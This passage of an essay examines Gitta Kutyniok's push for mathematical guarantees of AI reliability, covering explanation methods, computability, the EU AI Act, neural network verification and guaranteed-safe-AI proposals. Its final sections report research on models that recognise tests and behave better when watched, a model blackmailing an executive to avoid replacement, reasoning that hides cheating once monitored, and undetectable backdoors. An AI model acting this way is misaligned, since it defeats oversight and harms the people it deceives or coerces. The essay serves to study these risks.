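The result also depends on how one fills in the missing features. Suppose every bank customer has either savings or a guarantor, but not both. If one draws the missing facts from real customers instead of tossing coins, keeping the income alone always preserves the approval, and "income" is the full explanation at any δ. Kutyniok raised the same problem for images in her Barcelona slides. Replacing pixels with random noise can produce pictures unlike anything the network was built for, so its output on them may not be informative. She proposes filling the gaps with realistic content from a second network. Her group also moved from single pixels to larger building blocks, first wavelets in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) and later the shearlets of her early career. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021), the version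 her column cites, extends the method to audio signals and radio coverage maps.

A formal definition therefore doesn't end free interpretation by itself. A bank that wants to leave savings out of its explanation can set δ to 0.75, or fill the gaps in a way that suits it. To prevent this, a regulator would have to specify both, and neither choice is purely mathematical. The formula does at least make the bank's choices explicit, unlike a phrase such as "meaningful explanation".

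### Transparency as computability

Kutyniok's most direct attempt to define legal terms mathematically is *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024), written with Boche and Fono, her co-authors on the computability theorems. The paper discusses three terms. Algorithmic transparency means that the factors determining a result are visible to legislators, operators, users and others affected. Algorithmic accountability concerns who is responsible for harm. The right to explanation entitles an affected person to know all the relevant factors and their values. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok concentrate on transparency because they regard the other two as dependent on it.

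Boche and colleagues define transparency more narrowly than the everyday word suggests. A digital computer receives a real number as a sequence of approximations, and many sequences can represent the same number. One half, for example, can arrive as 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … or as 0.4, 0.49, 0.499, …. They call an implementation transparent if its result depends only on the number, not on which sequence represents it. They prove that a function has a transparent implementation on a digital computer exactly when it is Turing-computable, and on a Blum–Shub–Smale machine exactly when it is computable in that machine's sense. Since basis pursuit is not Turing-computable, no transparent digital algorithm solves it for all scanners.

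The equivalence follows almost directly from the definitions, because a program for a computable function must work with every description of the input. The link to the law depends on the definition of transparency. Under the theorem's definition, a trained network has a transparent implementation because it is Turing-computable, even if it has a billion weights and nobody can follow how it produces its output. Basis pursuit has no transparent implementation that works in general, although its rule fits on one line, so an official who asked for transparency would probably want the two classified the other way round.

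They call their condition a minimum requirement and note that the black-box behaviour of deep learning needs further analysis. They also accept that people could use AI systems that do not meet this condition. They write that self-driving cars might prevail simply by improving accident statistics, although this would leave a severe lack of trustworthiness and might cause liability problems. Waymo's record already supports the point about accident statistics.

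In her talk of 3 September, *From Mathematical Guarantees to Computational Limits of AI Interpretability*, Kutyniok (2026) combined the two lines of work. She argued that researchers usually judge explanations by whether they look plausible, but that a visually convincing explanation need not contain meaningful information about the model. She asked which properties an explanation should have and how far anyone can compute or verify them. The talk presented an approach with rigorous guarantees, including conditions that keep an explanation consistent with the original data, and then discussed computational limits and the difference between digital and analog machines.

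Another limit does not depend on the type of hardware she has in mind. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an AI system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Up to small terms, their inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log(\text{perplexity})]+\text{length of the explanation}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[C(Y\mid X)].$$

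Perplexity measures how badly the system predicts the right output Y, and C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from the input X. A completely faithful explanation lets a reader recompute the system's predictions, and if those predictions are good, little extra information is needed to determine Y. The explanation and that extra information together form a program that produces Y from X, so the explanation cannot be so short that their combined length falls below C(Y | X). Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are always incomplete. However, their theorem concerns explanations of everything a system does, and a person who was refused a loan wants to know about one decision.

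### What the law requires

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as one reason for regulation that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly. Kutyniok would recognize this concern, but none of the Act's main articles on these matters requires a proof.

According to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that describe their capabilities and limitations. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns this into checks an auditor could carry out, such as whether the system explains individual outputs, whether datasheets describe where the data came from, and whether the provider discloses known limitations. Article 15 requires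 an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it. Article 9 requires them to run a risk-management system and test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A test on a large enough sample of new cases, with the error margins described earlier, is a natural way to show whether a system meets such a threshold.

Under the right to explanation in Article 86, a person significantly harmed by a decision can ask whoever used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and recruitment, but generally not AI that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device. A patient whose scan a program has misread would usually have to rely on other law, so the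 right that Kutyniok cites most often largely doesn't cover her main example.

Mathematics could still affect how companies comply with the Act. Providers have to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the Act presumes that a system complies if it meets harmonised standards, the technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If such a standard formally defined robustness or explanation, companies would have a strong reason to use that definition.

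Those standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 only one was available. It covers quality management, or how a provider organizes its work, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates it to 14 October. The risk management standard was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC invited comments on it (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), and the logging standard is planned for publication in May 2027.

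The delay is one reason why the European Union postponed the high-risk duties. The amendment that did so, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As of December 2026, therefore, Articles 9, 13 and 15 do not yet bind anyone. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Omnibus only bought time and kept excessive demands on high-risk systems. Legislators who hear this complaint are unlikely to add a requirement for proofs.

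Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer already needs a CE mark before it can sell diagnostic AI software in the European Union. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, a notified body, which is an independent organization designated by a national authority, must audit the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents. The manufacturer has to verify and validate the software, show with clinical data that the benefits outweigh the risks, and keep collecting evidence after the product is on sale. The regulation does not require a proved bound on the network's error. The AI Act will add requirements for such devices in 2028, also based on testing, documentation and risk management.

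### What the person asking wants to know

One objection to defining explanations mathematically is that the definition may miss what a patient or a judge needs. In the loan example, an applicant might have no income, no savings and no guarantor. The smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal is "no income", since the program refuses everyone without an income. This explanation is correct and complete by the group's definition. But if the applicant finds a job and applies again, the program will refuse again, because it also requires savings or a guarantor. The explanation doesn't tell the applicant everything they would have to change to get the loan, which is what they wanted to know.

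The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar case in February 2025, in which an Austrian customer had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. *Why Algorithmic Transparency Matters* (2025) reads the judgment as making algorithmic transparency mandatory for companies. But the court required an explanation the customer can understand, not mathematical transparency. It held that handing over a complex formula is not sufficient, and suggested that it could help to say how different personal data would have changed the result. The court was applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which the right to an explanation has long been disputed. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, still calls it controversial.

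Boche and colleagues concede part of the objection in advance, writing that their definitions "may not capture all relevant nuances discussed in social, judicial, and political science" but do secure some aspects of trustworthiness. In her Barcelona slides, Kutyniok also names a more ambitious goal. She wants people to be able to question an AI about its reasons as they would question a human, so that a patient could ask whatever seemed important. But a system can give fluent reasons that had nothing to do with its decision, so her demand for reliable explanations would apply to these conversations too.

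The loan example doesn't show that mathematics is the wrong tool either. "The smallest change that would reverse the decision" is as precise as "the smallest set that preserves it", and it correctly identifies what the refused applicant needs, which is an income and either savings or a guarantor. But someone has to decide which of the two the law means before a mathematician can formalize it.

Kutyniok presents the law more simply to business audiences. In *Einführung in KI*, slides for a September 2025 webinar of the Bavarian chambers of industry and commerce, Kutyniok (2025) offers the AI Act as a remedy for misuse, naming the "right to an explanation" and "algorithmic transparency". The misuse she describes is fraud by deception and fake news. Neither principle would do much against fraudsters, because they don't intend to explain what they do. The Act's rules on labelling AI-generated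 content are more relevant to the problem.

The same slides list "restrictive laws" among Germany's particular problems, along with a shortage of IT specialists and public scepticism. Her example is data protection, and she cites a 2022 newspaper report of companies that had abandoned or never started innovation projects because of it. One can support the AI Act and still find data protection law too strict, but her column counts privacy violations among the failures of reliability. The Austrian customer also won a right to an explanation under the same law that she describes to businesses as an obstacle.

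## Her case within the wider debate on AI safety, from ChatGPT to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months journalists were asking Kutyniok about more than why networks misread traffic signs. LMU Munich's media list for her chair has two entries for 2022 and eighteen for 2023. One is an April 2023 article in the newspaper Tagesspiegel, with a headline about whether an AI could conquer the world. That month she also took viewers' questions on the public broadcaster ARD with Tiemo Wölken, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament. LMU Munich's *News overview* lists the topic as the opportunities and risks of AI. Its summary of the Tagesspiegel article mentions experts who wanted to pause development while researchers studied the risks, but doesn't attribute that demand to her.

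The experts' demand came from an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In her February 2024 preprint, Kutyniok calls it a manifesto "from Elon Musk and other tech leaders" and cites it as a sign of growing awareness of AI's potential and dangers, but doesn't say whether she agreed with it. She doesn't seem to have taken a public position on the pause or on the risk of human extinction, and there is no evidence that she signed an open letter on either.

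Her own question changed little. In a podcast that July, she asked whether truly reliable deep learning models can exist on given hardware, according to LMU Munich's *Women in AI & Robotics* (2023). One could argue from her premises that hospitals should wait for better theory before they rely on AI, but not that labs should stop training larger models, which the letter opposed.

In her September 2025 slides for Bavarian businesses, Kutyniok is optimistic about more capable AI. She names unreliability, energy use and misuse as the main general problems, and presents "superintelligent AI helpers for every situation" as an opportunity. She expects these helpers to amplify people's mental abilities and, with robots, their physical ones. She probably means very capable assistants, since she advises companies in the same slides to let AI assist and not decide alone. The following month, the Future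 of Life Institute published a statement against building superintelligence without proof of safety and public support. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who backed the statement, called it a "proposal to require adequate safety measures", The Decoder reported. Russell and Kutyniok both want strong assurance before people depend on AI, but Russell worries about losing control of it. In January 2026, Kutyniok's chair listed an interview with her under a similarly hopeful title, LMU Munich's *Wir stehen am Beginn einer neuen industriellen Revolution* (2026), or "We are at the beginning of a new industrial revolution".

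### Guarantees about the world

Russell also co-authored the AI safety proposal closest to Kutyniok's demand. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful or safety-critical AI should provide quantitative guarantees of safety. Such a guarantee has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm when certainty cannot be achieved.

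Kutyniok's error bounds concern a network's answers on a defined task, while Dalrymple and colleagues want to limit a system's effects on the world. For example, a theorem of Kutyniok's kind might guarantee that a network in an insulin pump never misestimates a patient's blood sugar by more than 10 milligrams per decilitre. That guarantee alone would not be enough to determine how much insulin is safe.

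For that, one needs a specification, such as "blood sugar must never fall below 70", and a world model, such as "one unit of insulin lowers it by at most 30". If the network reads g, the true value is at least g − 10, so a dose of u units is safe whenever

$$g-10-30u\ \ge\ 70.$$

The pump may give up to 2.3 units of insulin at a reading of 150. This proof uses the network's error bound, so the two programmes complement each other. With a looser bound, the pump would have to give less insulin.

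The example also shows how such a proof can fail. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so if the patient has just been running and each unit lowers blood sugar by 50, a dose of 2.3 units could take it from 140 to 25, which is life-threatening. The proof contains no mistake, but its world model does not include running. Andrew Dickson made this objection more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody has models of biology or society accurate enough to extend those proofs to the most serious AI threats.

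The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, began putting the idea into practice in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. ARIA planned to use capable but untrusted AI to design controllers for systems such as power grids and to produce proofs that the controllers are safe. In late 2025, it appears to have dropped a planned new machine-learning organization and concentrated on the mathematical tools because general-purpose models were improving so fast. At the end of 2026, the wider programme is still a research agenda, and no leading developer offers a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose model.

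### Writing down what counts as harm

Safe blood sugar is easy to specify because doctors already measure it and agree on a range, but no comparable number defines safety for a general-purpose assistant. A paragraph on how a pesticide affects the nerves helps a student and could also help a poisoner, so no list of forbidden texts separates harmful answers from harmless ones. The specification would have to cover the consequences of an answer, so the world model would have to include the people who read it.

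Kutyniok faces the same difficulty when she asks for mathematical definitions of legal terms. Her error bounds avoid it only where a task has right answers, such as detecting whether a scan shows a tumour. Advice on whether to leave a job has no agreed right answer against which to measure an error.

Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that they don't need to define all harm. A specification can cover one serious danger at a time, and engineers in fields such as power supply already have good models and written limits. This reply is sound for a grid controller, but it doesn't address the assistants that most people use, which brought AI risk to public attention in 2023.

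### How large a network can one verify?

Proving that a network meets a given specification is the subject of a separate field, neural network verification. The usual question is whether the network's answer stays the same for every input within a small distance ε of a given one. There are far too many such inputs to test individually, so verification programs calculate with whole ranges of values.

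For example, a network might take one input x between −1 and 1 and add the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each neuron's output can range from 0 to 1, so a program that tracks only these ranges computes a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. But the sum never exceeds 1, because the neurons are never active together. The program can prove this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0, and if x is negative, the first does, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases.

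Splitting gives exact answers, but each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could mean $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so there is probably no method that is fast on every network. They still verified properties of experimental networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. One property was that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

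Later tools discard most cases early by computing tighter ranges. Researchers compare them each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, where a tool must either prove a property or find an input that violates it before time runs out. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems, and α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. The best tools solve most of the problems in many of the sets, but the teams propose many of the problems themselves, so a high score doesn't mean that a typical network is easy to verify.

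The largest network in the competition's collection is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million weights. Kimi K2, a Chinese language model released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. The properties to be proved differ even more than the sizes. Most problems on image classifiers concern whether tiny changes in brightness can alter a label, and proving that kind of stability for a language model would reveal little about whether it gives dangerous advice.

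Some guarantees do scale to larger networks by combining theory with sampling. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image and let the network vote on them. If a share p of noisy copies, above one half, would get the winning label, no change to the image smaller than

$$R=\sigma z_p$$

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise and $z_p$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. The proof makes no use of the network's internal structure, so its size matters only for the cost of running it. Because p comes from a sample, the guarantee holds with a stated probability.

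With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. This covers many small disturbances, but not Kutyniok's example of stickers on a traffic sign. A sticker that covers 1,000 pixels, or 2% of a typical input image, and changes each of their three colour values by 0.5 has size $0.5\sqrt{3000}$, or about 27, which is far larger than R. Guaranteeing safety against stickers requires a mathematical description of what counts as a sticker and a different theorem.

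### Proofs written by AI

One response to the problem of scale is to verify what a large network produces instead of the network itself. A language model can write a control program of a few hundred lines along with a proof that the program is safe. A small, trusted proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof, regardless of the model's size or objectives. ARIA's programme is based on this idea.

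Until recently, the labor of writing proofs was a serious obstacle. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took around 20 person-years. AI has changed this. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A system that can do this should also be able to do much of the routine proving needed for verified software.

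Proofs now take less work to produce, which makes Kutyniok's demand more realistic than it was in 2021. But a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote down. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three formally verified systems, each of which runs across several computers. The bugs came from incomplete or wrong specifications, faults in the verification tools, and false assumptions about the unverified software around the system. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Proof had worked very well where people had applied it, and the remaining danger was where people had to describe what they wanted or what they were relying on. AI can draft those descriptions too, but somebody still has to judge whether they are right.

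### What frontier developers do instead

Developers of the most capable models rely mainly on tests. Capability evaluations measure whether a model could do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke harmful behaviour. Monitoring programs track a model's actions and written reasoning during use. A safety case combines the evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, an idea taken from industries such as nuclear power. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause harm, and that people can defer to credible AI advisers on whether it is safe.

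This approach applies to the models people actually use, and it doesn't need a complete definition of harm, since testers can recognize a bad answer when they see one. But the argument from inability gets weaker as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation organization METR (2026) measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need. It reports that the length of task a model can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so a single human attempt for comparison can take more than three working days.

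A harder problem arises if a model can tell that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Models can also behave differently when they say they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. These figures show a correlation in one artificial scenario, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that behaves well in tests will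 also behave well in real use.

More testing doesn't remove this error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases, recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. The measured rate will approach

$$(1-0.9)\times 1\% = 0.1\%$$

however many tests one runs. The difference between test and use is then a distribution shift that the model itself helps to create, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply.

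Reading the model's reasoning can expose some of this, but training can make that method unreliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

Mathematics supports the view that tests can miss deliberate faults. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show how a dishonest developer could build a network that misbehaves only on inputs carrying a secret digital signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester without the key could find any such input. But because these inputs exist, nobody could prove that the network is safe on all possible inputs, so a rule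 requiring such a proof would keep it out of use. This is a better reason for demanding guarantees than any in Kutyniok's early articles, although the rule would also exclude every safe network that is too large to verify.

### The risks her texts address

Kutyniok has not made this argument about deception herself. In her column, "safety" refers to accidents with robots and vehicles, and "security" to hacking. In her business slides, she adds hallucinations and notes that the performance of a large language model is much harder to analyse than that of a smaller network. The deception she mentions there is fraud by people. None of these texts covers models that behave well only while someone is checking, or models that resist correction.

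Her group's rate-distortion explanations might still help. This method looks for the smallest part of an input that preserves a model's output. If a model refuses a harmful request only because a phrase in it suggests it is being tested, that part should include the phrase. To find it, researchers would have to replace the rest of the text with realistic alternatives, and a long prompt has many possible combinations of words to check. They would also have to suspect that particular answer before they examined it.

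Kutyniok came closer to the newer concerns in December 2025, when she spoke to the engineering weekly VDI nachrichten about autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's notice *Gitta Kutyniok Featured in VDI Nachrichten on AI Ethics* (2025), she called for measurable criteria to guide the agents' decisions. Such criteria would be a first step towards a safety specification. But an agent that recognizes tests could meet the criteria during an evaluation and ignore them afterwards, so they would also have to apply when the agent is in use.

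Her stated priorities have otherwise stayed the same. When the European research network ELLIS made her a fellow in April 2026, she described her research as concerned with "trustworthy, reliable, and energy-efficient AI systems" (LMU Munich's *AI Research* (2026)). The following month, her chair gave its aims as making AI reliable, interpretable and energy-efficient (LMU Munich (2026)). She has some contact with AI safety research through co-authors. MCML's *Research Group Gitta Kutyniok* lists a 2026 workshop paper on measuring redundancy inside neural networks and pruning them, written with Lucius Bushnaq, who previously worked at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The workshop's subject is efficient deep learning.
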